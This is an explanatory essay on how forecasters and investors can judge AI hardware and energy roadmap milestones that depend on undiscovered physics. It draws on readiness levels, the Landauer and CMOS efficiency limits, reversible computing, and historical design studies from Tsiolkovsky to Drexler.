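# AI roadmaps that depend on undiscovered physics: how forecasters and investors can assess them

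## What it means for a milestone to have no mechanism

A technology roadmap lists the advances a company or an industry needs to reach a goal, usually with a date or a size for each. Roadmaps for artificial intelligence (AI) cover the chips AI runs on, the electricity those chips use and, increasingly, the inventions people expect AI to make. Engineers know roughly how to deliver much of this, but some entries depend on physics or technology that nobody has yet worked out.

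One such entry comes from Unconventional AI, a startup that aims to build a new kind of computer. Its founder, Naveen Rao, is a former head of AI at the software company Databricks. In 2026 the company released an image generator called Un-0, and Rao said the approach behind it could eventually cut AI's power use by a factor of a thousand. The company had not built a chip. Un-0 ran on a software simulation of one, according to The Next Web's *Unconventional AI releases its first model, built on an oscillator architecture*, and the company gave no date for commercial hardware. Investors had put in $475 million in December 2025, at a valuation of about $4.5 billion.

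A milestone is a dated or quantified goal in a roadmap. Its mechanism is the physical process by which someone would reach it, together with a design that uses the process. A milestone has no mechanism if nobody has identified such a process or shown that it works. Often the gap is in the enabling science, the knowledge engineers need before they can start work towards the goal.

A milestone can have a mechanism before the theory is finished, as long as engineers have an effect they can repeat and a design that uses it. Resistive memory stores a bit by using one voltage to open a conductive path through a material and another to erase it. The engineer H.-S. Philip Wong, who was at IBM in the early 2000s, recalled in Quanta Magazine (2022) that an award-winning colleague working on this memory admitted he did not fully understand the physics. Researchers at Samsung could still repeat the effect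 and design around it, and in 2004 they announced that they had built the memory on top of an ordinary computing chip.

### Chips and how people measure their efficiency

Most of these milestones concern computing hardware. A transistor is a microscopic switch that a voltage opens and closes, and a modern AI chip holds many billions of them. Nearly all digital chips use CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor), a technology that pairs two opposite types of transistor so that one blocks the current while the other lets it through. A CMOS circuit therefore draws much of its power when its switches change state, although some current leaks the rest of the time.

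A chip's efficiency is usually measured in FLOP per joule, the number of floating-point operations (a kind of arithmetic operation) it performs for each joule of energy. A watt is one joule per second, so a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second while drawing 1,000 watts delivers 10^12 FLOP per joule. Rao projects an improvement of three orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1,000. That would raise the chip's efficiency to 10^15 FLOP per joule, enough to do its present work on one watt.

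### Targets and forecasts

A target is something people must achieve for a plan to hold, whereas a forecast is what someone expects to happen. The two can look identical on a chart, and roadmap readers often mistake one for the other.

Krishnamoorthy's slides for Unconventional AI, *The next substrate for intelligence*, explicitly present the efficiency gain as a target: "Goal: 1000x efficiency in 5 years". They also present biology as an "existence proof". Brains do show that physics allows very energy-efficient information processing, but they don't show how to manufacture hardware that achieves it.

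Moore's law began as an extrapolation and later became a plan. In 1965 Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, noticed that the number of transistors on a circuit was doubling every year, and he projected that the trend would continue. In 1975 he revised the doubling time to two years. *Prolegomena To Any Future Device Physics* (Friedman and Hanbicki, 2021) describes how the observation then became a self-fulfilling prophecy and a roadmap for the whole semiconductor industry. Companies planned to meet the projected rate, which helped sustain it for decades.

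Unconventional AI's target of a thousandfold gain in energy efficiency in five years would require about ten doublings, or one every six months. At Moore's pace of one doubling every two years, ten doublings would take twenty years. This compares only the pace, since Moore's curve tracks transistor density, not energy efficiency. Moore also had a measured trend by the time the industry adopted his curve as a goal, while Unconventional AI has fewer than 50 employees and no measured chip from which to project a trend. These differences don't make the target foolish, but setting it isn't evidence that anyone will reach it.

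### Four grades of ignorance

"Nobody knows how to do this" covers several quite different situations. Four grades are worth keeping apart:

1. The goal conflicts with known physical law. A conventional chip that erased information for less than the Landauer limit, the least energy it takes to erase one bit at a given temperature, would belong here.

2. Known law allows the goal, but nobody has shown the effect it needs. Unconventional AI's thousandfold saving sits here for now. Coupled oscillators are ordinary physics, but the company has no oscillator hardware on which anyone could measure the saving.

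3. Somebody has shown the effect, but nobody has a design that a factory could make in quantity. A laboratory device at Loughborough is a likely example. It processes changing data in the physics of its material instead of in software, and Loughborough University's *Brain-inspired chip could make some AI tasks up to 2,000 times more* reports the efficiency gain in its title. The semiconductor industry's own roadmaps used to colour such entries red.

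4. A design exists and only engineering remains. Naveen Verma, an electrical engineer at Princeton, has developed a chip from five inventions of his laboratory. Princeton University's *The next AI frontier* puts its promise at ten times the energy efficiency of the best existing chips.

Only the Princeton case has a full mechanism. The Loughborough device has half of one, because it has a process but no production design. The most finished of these designs also has by far the smallest promised improvement, a factor of ten compared with a thousand or two thousand. Three examples picked for illustration can't establish a rule, but this is what one would expect if developers discover losses as they turn an effect into a device and the device into a machine.

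The grade applies to the milestone, not the technology, which is easy to forget once hardware exists. Normal Computing, a startup funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), also has a roadmap that aims for a thousandfold gain in efficiency. In June 2025 it made the CN101, which ARIA (2026) describes as the first thermodynamic computing chip, meaning that it uses the random noise in its circuits, which ordinary chips spend power to suppress. That puts Normal ahead of a company with only a simulation. But ARIA calls the chip the first step on the roadmap, and a company can complete a first step before anyone has demonstrated the effect that would supply the rest of the gain.

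### NASA's readiness levels, and what they leave out

Engineers have a standard scale for grading immature technology, called technology readiness levels. NASA introduced it in the 1970s, and the US Department of Defense has required it in new procurement programmes since 2001. The scale now runs from 1 to 9, and the bottom three levels matter most here. NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* places a technology at level 1 when researchers have observed and reported the basic principles. At level 2 someone has formulated an application, but without experimental proof or detailed analysis. At level 3 analysis and laboratory work provide a proof of concept for the critical function. To move beyond level 3, a team must document results that confirm its predictions of the key parameters. At level 4 a rough assembly works in a laboratory, and at level 9 the system has flown a mission.

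The four grades fit onto this scale only loosely:

| Grade of ignorance | Nearest readiness level | What would move the milestone on |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts with known law | None | A change in accepted physics, or a different goal |
| Allowed, but effect not shown | Below 1, or 1 to 2 | An experiment that shows the effect at a useful size |
| Effect shown, no manufacturable design | 3 to 5 | A design that survives scaling up |
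| Design exists | 6 to 8 | Money, time and testing |

The scale is loose partly because it was made for a space agency, which may need one working unit. A chip company needs millions at a price customers will pay, so a technology can reach a high level on NASA's scale and still have no manufacturable design. Simulations are also hard to place on it. NASA accepts modelling as part of the evidence for level 3, and Un-0 shows that simulated oscillators can generate images. But the key parameter in Rao's claim is energy, and a simulation running on ordinary processors cannot measure how much an oscillator chip would use, so on energy the claim is still at level 2.

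The scale's more serious limitation here is that it has no level for a principle nobody has observed. The US National Academies illustrate level 2 with superconductors that work at relatively high temperatures. Once physicists had observed the phenomenon, others could begin to propose uses for it. A roadmap written in 1985, a year before the discovery, could have called for such a material, but no readiness level would have described it.

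A technology readiness level also measures neither the effort needed to reach the next level nor the likelihood of getting there. These are two of the fifteen problems with the scale that Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar (2015) collected in *Technology Readiness Levels at 40*, after interviewing engineers and managers at seven organisations, including NASA, BP and Google. People mostly estimate the likelihood by gut instinct. A low level doesn't necessarily mean a hard problem. A BP manager described valves that were at level 3 only because nobody had tested them under the sea, and that a session in a pressure chamber would quickly raise to level 5. A milestone that depends on an undiscovered effect might be just one level lower than those valves and be out of reach for decades. To address this, NASA also assesses what its *Technology Assessment/Insertion* calls the "advancement degree of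 difficulty".

Technology readiness levels apply to components one at a time, but Olechowski and colleagues found that many of the worst delays arise when the components have to work together. NASA's rule is that a system is only as ready as its least ready element, so a single part at level 2 puts the whole machine at level 2. The rule is also useful for reading AI roadmaps. A plan that depends on an effect nobody has seen is no more ready than that effect, even if the rest of the plan is forty pages of sound engineering.

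The last weakness is that the grade depends on who assigns it. An engineering manager at John Deere told the researchers that whoever favours a technology always rates its level higher than everybody else does. A company has a strong incentive to do the same when it grades its own roadmap.

Still, higher levels have been associated with smaller overruns and delays. Olechowski and colleagues cite a study of 62 US defence programmes in which those whose technologies had reached level 7 by the start of system development finished practically on time and on budget. Development costs for the rest grew by 32% on average, and they ran 20 months late. But somebody had judged all of these programmes fit to start. A milestone at level 1 or 2 may never be reached, and an average overrun doesn't help estimate that risk.

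### Where AI plans contain such milestones

This is most visible in efficiency and new hardware, as with the chips above. It also happens in energy supply, where the best-known statement came from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. On 16 January 2024 he told a Bloomberg event at Davos that future AI would use vastly more power than people expected, and that "there's no way to get there without a breakthrough" (Reuters, *OpenAI CEO Altman says at Davos future AI depends on energy breakthrough*, 2024). In Fortune's fuller account (2024), he said the breakthrough could be nuclear fusion, "radically cheaper" solar power with storage, or something else on a massive scale.

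Taken literally, Altman's statement sets a target that the world must meet if AI is to "get there". It has no date or quantity, and he did not say where "there" is. AI companies have kept expanding since then without fusion power, but the wording is too vague to tell whether he was wrong or the point he had in mind is still some way off. His options also differ in kind, because solar panels and batteries already exist and need to become radically cheaper, whereas no fusion plant yet supplies a grid.

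Helion, a fusion startup that Altman chairs, has put a date on one of those options. It raised $465 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $15.5 billion, and Tech Times' *Helion Raises $465 Million at $15.5 Billion as Sam Altman's Fusion Bet* (2026) gives 2028 as its target for supplying power to Microsoft, a milestone that outsiders can check. Altman's public remarks on energy have varied in tone. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by Sam Altman*, quotes him defending AI's energy use on the ground that training a human takes a lot of energy too. In November 2026 he told Adipec, an energy conference in Abu Dhabi, that energy was the biggest challenge facing the industry, according to Gnana (2026), in *‘No room for debate’ over human control of AI, says Sam Altman*. EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Must Retain Control as OpenAI Expands UAE AI Deals* (2026) has the milder "a major challenge",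 but both versions are weaker than a claim that a breakthrough is necessary.

A plan may also leave the mechanism for a future AI to find. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra expects a large population of superhuman AI agents to develop things like molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes this forecast and observes that hardly anyone has worked out how hard such technologies are to build.

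### Two ways of being wrong

Readers of these roadmaps can make two mistakes. False belief is expecting a milestone that has no mechanism to be reached, and false dismissal is writing off one that is later reached. Demanding a full explanation first leads to false dismissal fairly often. Researchers in the middle of the twentieth century did not see what resistive memory could offer energy-efficient computing, and they did not need it for the small programs of the day. Friedman and Hanbicki note that people have been announcing the end of Moore's law for more than twenty years, while engineers kept finding ways around each obstacle.

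Which mistake is worse depends on who is making it. If someone loses B by believing in a milestone that fails and D by dismissing one that arrives, and the chance of arrival is p, acting on the milestone makes sense when p × D is larger than (1 − p) × B, that is, when p is greater than B / (B + D). An investor who stands to lose $1 or miss a gain of $99 should act at any chance above 1%. The threshold can be much higher for electricity companies, which in the US plan to spend nearly $1.5 trillion by 2030, largely because of AI data centres. If a utility cancelled power stations because it was counting on a thousandfold improvement in chips that never came, its customers would be short of electricity. If it built the stations and the chips did come, it would own capacity nobody needed. Assuming those two losses are about equal, the utility should ignore the chips until their chance of arriving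 on time passes 50%. At an estimate of 5%, it should therefore keep building, even though the investor should buy.

Forecasters and investors don't need certainty, but they need some idea of how likely a milestone is to be reached. If a mechanism exists, engineers can help them estimate this by inspecting the design, pricing the parts and testing the weakest component. If no mechanism exists, there is nothing to inspect in this way, so any estimate has to rest on other evidence.

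## Physical limits and design studies: what can be shown possible in advance

Physics offers two kinds of evidence about machines nobody can build yet. A physical limit caps how much any future machine could improve on today's. A design study is a calculation showing that a particular machine would work if somebody could build it. Outsiders can check both without help from the company that wrote the roadmap.

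### The least energy a bit can cost

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that a computer must give off heat whenever it erases information. Before erasure a bit may be 0 or 1, and afterwards it has only one possible state. The bit has lost entropy (a measure of disorder) equal to k ln 2. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much, and they gain it as heat. The least energy this takes is the Landauer limit:

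E = kT ln 2

Here T is the temperature in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, the limit is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, so one joule allows at most 3.5 × 10^20 erasures.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) converts this into a limit on AI chips. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two of them and returns one, so it loses at least 8 bits. Forethought rounds that up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps and rounds the number of erasures down to 3 × 10^20 per joule, which gives a limit of 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. It estimated that chips in March 2025 achieved about 10^13 FLOP per joule, leaving room for about 6.5 orders of magnitude of improvement, or a factor of three million.

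The figure for 2026 is similar. NVIDIA specifies that a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of its Rubin chips performs 7 × 10^20 dense 8-bit operations a second, or 7 × 10^12 FLOP per joule for the whole site. A single Rubin performs 1.75 × 10^16 a second. If it draws 2,300 watts, a figure that Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* attributes to an unofficial source, the chip alone performs 7.6 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. Forethought's 10^13 was a generous round number, so these lower figures do not mean that chips have become less efficient since it wrote. The unrounded limit is about five million times the Rubin site's efficiency, a gap of 6.7 orders of magnitude.

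Cooling a chip lowers the Landauer limit, but the energy needed for refrigeration cancels the saving. Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, studied a vortex, a tiny whirlpool of current in a superconductor, that can store a bit by jumping between two resting places. Flipping the bit at -269°C takes an estimated five times the Landauer limit for that temperature, according to Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*. The limit there is only about a seventieth of its room-temperature value, but even a perfect refrigerator would need about 71 joules to carry each joule of heat up to room temperature. With refrigeration included, flipping the bit would take about five times the room-temperature limit with a perfect refrigerator, and considerably more with a real one. The experiment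 does show that one bit can get surprisingly near the limit for its operating temperature.

### How much of the headroom ordinary chips could use

A stricter ceiling applies to chips of the kind the industry now makes. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated it for the research group Epoch. They began with the Landauer limit and added what a working chip needs. (They print the limit as 4 × 10^-21 joules, which is kT without the ln 2, but the slip is far smaller than the uncertainty in their result.)

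The largest addition is for reliability. Thermal noise can push a bit over an energy barrier of height E with a probability of about e^(-E/kT) at each attempt. If the barrier is only kT ln 2 high, that probability is one half, which is too high to store data. Reducing it to one in 10^15 requires a barrier about 50 times higher. Ho and colleagues allow a factor of 10 to 100 for this.

They then add the energy lost in transistors to the energy lost in the wires between them:

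E = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

Q is the heat from one transistor switching, and N is the number of switching events (and of wires charged) per operation. C is the capacitance of a metre of wire, L the average length of a wire and V the voltage. Each of these is uncertain, N by a factor of 100, so the calculation was repeated many times with values drawn at random from a range for each. Leakage current was negligible. The central estimate was 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, about 207 times the efficiency of NVIDIA's H100, a leading chip in 2023.

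We can redo the comparison with Rubin, a chip that does 4-bit arithmetic. Ho and colleagues had only a 16-bit figure for the H100, and converted it by assuming that energy per operation scales with the square of the number of bits. On that assumption, a chip should do 16 times as many operations at 4 bits as at 16 bits, but Rubin does only about nine times as many. Its headroom under the CMOS ceiling is therefore about 180-fold if we compare 16-bit figures and about 340-fold if we compare 4-bit figures.

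| | 4-bit operations per joule | Multiple of a Rubin site |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin site, 2026 | 1.4 × 10^13 | 1 |
| Central estimate of the CMOS ceiling (Ho and colleagues) | 4.7 × 10^15 | about 340 |
| Landauer limit, at 5 erasures per operation | 7 × 10^19 | about 5 million |

The CMOS ceiling and the Landauer limit differ by a factor of about 15,000, and this part of the headroom needs a technology nobody has identified. The gap breaks down roughly as follows. In the middle of Ho and colleagues' ranges, a switch uses 60 times the energy of the Landauer limit, and an operation takes 300 switches compared with the five erasures in the table, which is another factor of 60. The wires about double the total. The remaining factor of two comes from the width of the ranges.

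The Landauer row also sets the ceiling too high for conventional circuits, because it assumes five erasures per 4-bit operation. That count is possible only if the circuit disposes of its intermediate results without erasing them. The minimal 4-bit multiplier that Ho and colleagues describe has 16 AND gates and 12 adders, which together produce about 40 bits. A conventional circuit overwrites all of these on the next calculation. At 40 erasures per operation, the ceiling is nearly an order of magnitude lower, so a chip that reached Forethought's limit would have to be partly reversible.

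Below the CMOS ceiling, engineers at least know what kind of work to do. In June 2026 IBM announced a chipmaking process that stacks transistors vertically. Lee (2026), in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room*, reports that the new technology is up to 70% more energy efficient than its predecessor, a 2021 chip, and could reach the market in about five years. A 340-fold gain in efficiency would take eleven successive improvements of 70%.

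### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies only to erasure, and a computer does not have to erase anything. Adding 2 and 2 to get 4 loses information, because 1 and 3 would have given the same answer. A machine that kept its inputs could run the sum backwards, and the limit would not require it to release any heat. Landauer considered this but gave up on it because the stored inputs would soon fill the memory. His colleague Charles Bennett solved this problem in 1973, as Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) explains. The machine runs a calculation forwards, copies out the answer, then runs the calculation backwards, which clears the working memory without erasing it. This takes twice as long, but in 1989 Bennett showed that a little extra memory removes much of the delay.

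In practice, the possible energy saving is much larger than the Landauer heat. Ho and colleagues list 10^-16 joules as the low end for switching a present-day gate, which is 35,000 times the Landauer limit. An ordinary gate dumps its electric charge and turns all that energy into heat. To reuse the charge, a circuit has to lead it back out along a conducting path. *RENESIS* (2026), which describes a design tool for such circuits, points out that this path exists only if the circuit un-computes its state. Discarding a bit therefore wastes the full switching energy, most of which a reversible circuit could in principle recover.

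The circuit also has to change its voltages gradually, which engineers call adiabatic operation. Abruptly charging a capacitance C to a voltage V through a resistance R wastes ½CV² of energy as heat. If the voltage rises over a time t much longer than RC, the waste is about (RC/t) × CV², so doubling t halves it. In 2022 Hannah Earley, then at Cambridge, worked out precisely how the heat a reversible computer produces depends on its speed.

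Earley has since co-founded Vaire Computing, a London startup that makes reversible chips, and her case for using them in AI rests on this relationship. AI work divides easily among many chips. At half the clock speed, each chip performs half as many operations and uses half as much energy on each, so it draws a quarter of the power. Twice as many chips can then do the same work with half the electricity, as FirstPrinciples explains.

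The second chip costs far more than the electricity it saves. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 in August 2023 and five years of its electricity at about $3,000, so the buyer would spend another $30,000 to save about $1,500. A thousandfold saving by this method alone would take a thousand times as many chips, each running a thousand times slower, and leakage would reduce the saving because slow circuits leak for longer. The economics improve where a data centre cannot get more power from the grid at any price, or if reversible chips turn out to be cheap. Cooler chips can also sit closer together.

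JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, recommended this route in 1984. Since then about a dozen programmes have made adiabatic test chips. DeBenedictis (2026), in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, reports that many worked as expected but none led to anything commercial. He blames the inductor, the coil that takes energy back from the chip and returns it on the next cycle. Ordinary coils lose too much of the energy they store, a problem researchers had identified by 1993.

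DeBenedictis also says funding kept the field in an "infinite loop". Each failed project left a list of limitations, which the next team's funders judged to be acceptable risks. They paid for another test chip, which reached the same point. His proposed solution is a superconducting inductor that stores more energy in less space. He estimates that one layer would be enough for a small chip that controls quantum computers at 4 K, but that converting a high-end AI chip would take hundreds of layers.

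Vaire's first chip, Ice River, puts the energy-recycling supply on the same silicon as the reversible logic. Before the chip arrived from the factory, the company's simulations predicted that the supply would recycle 50% of its energy (Clarke, *Vaire tips 'reversible computing' circuit that recycles 50% of energy*). When Vaire tested the chip in August 2025, it used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation (Science News, *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*). The predicted and measured figures are not quite the same quantity, and the logic was deliberately simple. Using 30% less energy is a 1.4-fold gain in efficiency, smaller than the gain IBM announced for its next conventional process. DeBenedictis, who has many criticisms of the field, told Science News that Vaire was "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it. In April 2026,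 Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* still described the company's silicon as a proof of concept.

Reversible computing therefore belongs in the third grade of ignorance, where somebody has shown the effect but nobody has a design that can be manufactured at scale. Vaire states on its website a "deep belief that all computation will be reversible in 15 years". The strongest support for that timeline is that no law of physics rules it out.

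### From headroom to progress

Headroom is the amount of improvement that physics allows, and it doesn't predict how much will happen. Headroom of a factor of five million is not evidence that chips will improve by even a factor of a thousand, because it would be the same if nobody ever improved a chip again.

Limits are better at refuting claims, but the limits that apply to everything are too loose to refute much. Dan Roberts, a physicist and AI researcher, gives an extreme case in *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*. About 10^37 AI chips piled together would collapse into a black hole, so no computer can have unbounded power. He then asks whether any feat that people fear or hope for from AI is possible with 10^36 chips but impossible with 10^37, and concludes that the limit probably doesn't matter for AI as a technology. The Landauer limit is much closer to today's technology,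 but it still rules out only irreversible machines millions of times more energy-efficient than today's, which hardly anyone is promising.

Ho and colleagues' ceiling is tight enough to matter because it covers only digital chips that represent data by electric charge, operate irreversibly, keep memory separate from logic and contain no engineered nanomaterials. It does not apply to proposals that use analogue circuits, light or reversible logic.

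Unconventional AI's thousandfold goal can be checked against Ho and colleagues' estimate, which has a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude. If the distribution is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the chance that ordinary chips have room for another factor of 1,000 is between about 14% and 25%, depending on whether one starts from Rubin's 16-bit or 4-bit figure. So a company that promised this with conventional CMOS would probably be promising something impossible. Unconventional AI proposes coupled oscillators, which the estimate doesn't cover. The calculation supports the company's view that it needs a different kind of machine, but doesn't show whether oscillators could reach the goal.

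Estimated limits for a particular technology also go out of date. Michael Frank, who now works at Vaire, estimated in 2005 that the technology of the day could reach about 10 billion 64-bit operations per joule. Rubin, which NVIDIA designed mainly for much less precise arithmetic, reaches about 14 billion at its reported power. Frank wasn't necessarily wrong, since he was writing about 2005 technology and gave no range of uncertainty, but it would have been a mistake to treat his figure as a permanent limit.

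A date has to come from another source, usually a trend. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the improvement in AI hardware's energy efficiency at roughly 40% a year. At that rate, chips would use up the CMOS headroom in 15 to 17 years and reach the Landauer limit in about 46. The first date is a reasonable extrapolation, but part of the recent gain came from using fewer bits, and designers who have gone from 16 bits to 4 can halve the number only twice more. For 16-bit arithmetic, Rubin at its reported power is only about 20% more efficient than the H100. The second date has almost no support, because for most of those 46 years the trend would depend on inventions nobody has made.

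### The brain as an existence proof

To show that a large gain is possible, people often point to the brain, as Unconventional AI's slides do. It runs on about 20 watts, less than a hundredth of what a Rubin chip reportedly draws, and it does things no chip did until recently. Matching it doesn't require a new law of nature, which is an advantage over a milestone with no working example.

The size of the possible gain is harder to infer from the brain. Forethought puts the computation in a human lifetime's learning at about 10^24 FLOP. Over thirty years at 20 watts, the brain uses 1.9 × 10^10 joules, so it performs about 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, around seven times the 8-bit figure for a Rubin site. This estimate is very uncertain. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith thought matching the brain might take anywhere from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP a second. That range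 would make the brain anywhere from less than a tenth as efficient as Rubin to about 700 times more efficient. So even the most favourable figure does not show that a thousandfold gain in operations per joule is possible.

The brain's larger advantage may be that it needs fewer operations to learn. Forethought compares the 10^24 FLOP of human learning with a projected 10^29 for training GPT-6, and infers that software could become at least five orders of magnitude more efficient. That gap comes from the method of learning, so building perfect artificial neurons and training them the way AI companies train models today would provide none of this gain.

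The brain's efficiency is not an upper limit either. Forethought thinks better data and algorithms could make AI training four to ten orders of magnitude more efficient than the brain, though the width of that range shows how uncertain any such estimate is.

### Rockets and satellites

A design study goes further than a limit or an existence proof, because it describes a particular machine. The classic case is the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who in 1903 published a calculation showing that rockets could reach space. A rocket moves by throwing mass backwards, and it has to carry that mass with it. Tsiolkovsky's equation relates the speed a rocket gains, Δv, to the speed of its exhaust, v, and to its mass before and after burning its fuel:

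Δv = v × ln(m_before / m_after)

Reaching a low orbit takes about 9.4 km/s, including what the rocket loses to gravity and air resistance. Liquid hydrogen burning in liquid oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 km/s. The rocket's mass at launch must then be e^(9.4/4.4), or about 8.5, times its mass in orbit, so fuel and oxygen make up 88% of the launch mass. Such a rocket is difficult but possible to build, especially if it drops its empty tanks as it climbs. A gunpowder rocket has an exhaust speed of about 1 km/s, so each tonne that reaches orbit, including the engine and casing, would require e^9.4, or about 12,000, tonnes at launch. Dropping empty casings can't bring that below 12,000 tonnes, because the same figure applies even if the casings weigh nothing.

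Tsiolkovsky could thus use one short equation to rule out existing rockets and identify a kind that people could build. The result depended on a single number, the exhaust speed, which a chemist could estimate from the energy in the fuel. He had no pumps, cooled combustion chamber or guidance system, but none of these could change the mass ratio. The first rocket reached space 41 years later, as Epoch AI notes in its 2026 essay on AI futurism.

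The argument also applied only to gunpowder, though a reader could easily have concluded that no solid fuel would ever work. Later solid fuels reached exhaust speeds of about 2.7 km/s, for which the mass ratio is a little over 30, and in 1961 the American Scout rocket put a satellite into orbit on solid fuel alone.

Arthur C. Clarke's study of communications satellites also rested on a simple idea. A satellite orbiting above the equator, about 42,000 km from the centre of the Earth, takes one day to go round, so it appears to stand still from the ground. Clarke, then a radio specialist in the Royal Air Force, pointed out in the magazine *Wireless World* in 1945 that three such satellites could relay signals to nearly the whole world. The orbit follows from Newton's laws, and the radio power required follows from known engineering. He was wrong about much of the rest. He pictured crewed space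 stations, and in a letter to the same magazine he suggested that the idea was perhaps half a century away. The first satellite in such an orbit was launched in 1964, nineteen years after he wrote.

### Drexler's molecular machines

The engineer K. Eric Drexler argued in a 1981 paper, and at length in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*, that machines the size of large molecules could build products by moving reactive molecules into place one after another. This is the molecular nanotechnology that Ajeya Cotra expects superhuman AI to develop.

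Much of *Nanosystems* consists of calculations like Tsiolkovsky's. One concerns whether heat would shake a molecular arm too much for it to place anything. An arm of stiffness s jitters by about √(kT/s), where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre jitters by about 0.02 nanometres, while the bond between two carbon atoms in diamond is 0.15 nanometres long. Drexler is therefore right that a stiff enough arm can aim at a single atom.

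In *Scientific American* in 2001, Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, raised two objections to the chemistry of Drexler's machines. The first, "fat fingers", was that controlling a reaction means controlling every atom around the site, and there isn't room there for that many manipulators, since they are made of atoms themselves. The second, "sticky fingers", was that an atom would bond to the manipulator and not come off. Drexler replied that he had never proposed a finger for each atom. Ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins in living cells, assemble precise structures without such fingers, and he said his machines would likewise bring whole reactive molecules together. In their published exchange of 2003, Smalley accepted that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry, but said that they do it in water and cannot make steel or silicon chips. He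 asked what chemistry Drexler's machines would use if they worked without water.

The ribosome assembles proteins, so Smalley's objections don't prove that molecular assemblers are impossible. They are a better argument that Drexler's design was incomplete. Drexler could calculate the stiffness of an arm from textbook physics, but a useful factory needs a long list of reactions that each work almost every time, and he had no measurements of those reactions.

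The US National Research Council came to a similar view in *A Matter of Size*, its 2006 review of the government's nanotechnology programme. Its committee accepted that the theoretical calculations could be done, but did not think anybody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency that such systems would eventually reach, or which line of research would lead to them. It recommended funding researchers who could link the theory to experiments. One of the few such experiments took place in 2003, when a team in Osaka used the tip of a microscope to pull single silicon atoms out of a surface and put others back. This shows that an atom can be placed mechanically, just as the superconducting vortex shows that a bit can flip near the Landauer limit. Drexler's calculations could not show how to get from placing one atom to building a factory.

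Drexler claimed that the machines were possible, and nobody has refuted him, so it would be unfair to call his work a failure. But an investor who took *Nanosystems* in 1992 as a sign that the products were coming would still be waiting more than thirty years later.

### Design studies with AI added

Epoch AI wants more of this work, and its July 2026 essay proposes a three-step procedure for studying the technologies that a future AI is supposed to invent. The analyst first defines one technology concretely, for instance a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself from local materials and launches the copies onwards. The analyst then states assumptions about how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what machinery they can operate. Finally, the analyst estimates how long the AI workers would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

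Epoch AI found only one public example, Damon Binder's study of energy production after human-level AI. Binder designed a minimal solar power system that an economy with plentiful robot labour could build, and found that the system could double in size in a matter of weeks.

The essay answers the objection that the future is too uncertain for such studies to be useful by citing Tsiolkovsky and Clarke. It concedes that it chose these examples to make its point, and that the record might look much worse if we could see all the failed attempts. It also argues that futurists have been better forecasters than people assume, and that a design study is easier than a forecast because it only has to show a plausible route, given enough resources, without naming a date.

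The concession is more serious than the essay suggests, because nobody has counted how many serious design studies have been attempted. Two successes out of four would make such studies excellent evidence of what gets built, but two out of two hundred would make them nearly useless. Forecasters can still look at why a given study succeeded. Tsiolkovsky's and Clarke's depended on one or two quantities that people could already measure or calculate, while Drexler's depended on hundreds that they couldn't. A study of self-copying probes looks much more like Drexler's.

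Epoch AI has a good answer to people who think superintelligence is too strange to model. If an analyst can show that a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could build a technology within a few years, then a billion smarter ones could build it too. Showing that expert-level AIs would fail doesn't rule out success by smarter ones, but it does clarify which ability is in dispute.

Design studies have the easier job when they only have to show that something is possible, as Tsiolkovsky did for reaching space by rocket. The proposal lacks that advantage because its third step is to estimate how long the work would take. Clarke calculated the geostationary orbit to within half a percent, but his guess at how long the world would take to use it was off by about thirty years.

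## Putting a probability on a discovery nobody can describe

Clarke could calculate an orbit but had to guess the date. A forecaster has even less to calculate from when a milestone has no known mechanism, and usually assigns it a probability instead. Two well-known arguments in philosophy suggest that even assigning a probability is a mistake.

Karl Popper made the first argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), against what he called historicism, meaning theories like Marx's that claim to predict how societies will develop. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, lays out the argument in five steps. The growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history. So there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical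 physics, and historicism fails. McDonough gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who forecast mass starvation because he could not know what later generations would learn about producing food.

Popper's argument depends mostly on the claim that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. He found this claim convincing in itself, because if knowledge really grows, people cannot already know now what they will only learn later. He also offered a formal proof that no predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results, because by the time it had done the work to get the answer, it would be too late for a prediction. *Can we predict the future course of history?* recounts that Popper first made a weaker case in *The Poverty of Historicism*. He thought his arguments from the 1930s showed only that historicism was a poor method, and he regarded the later proof as the refutation of historicism.

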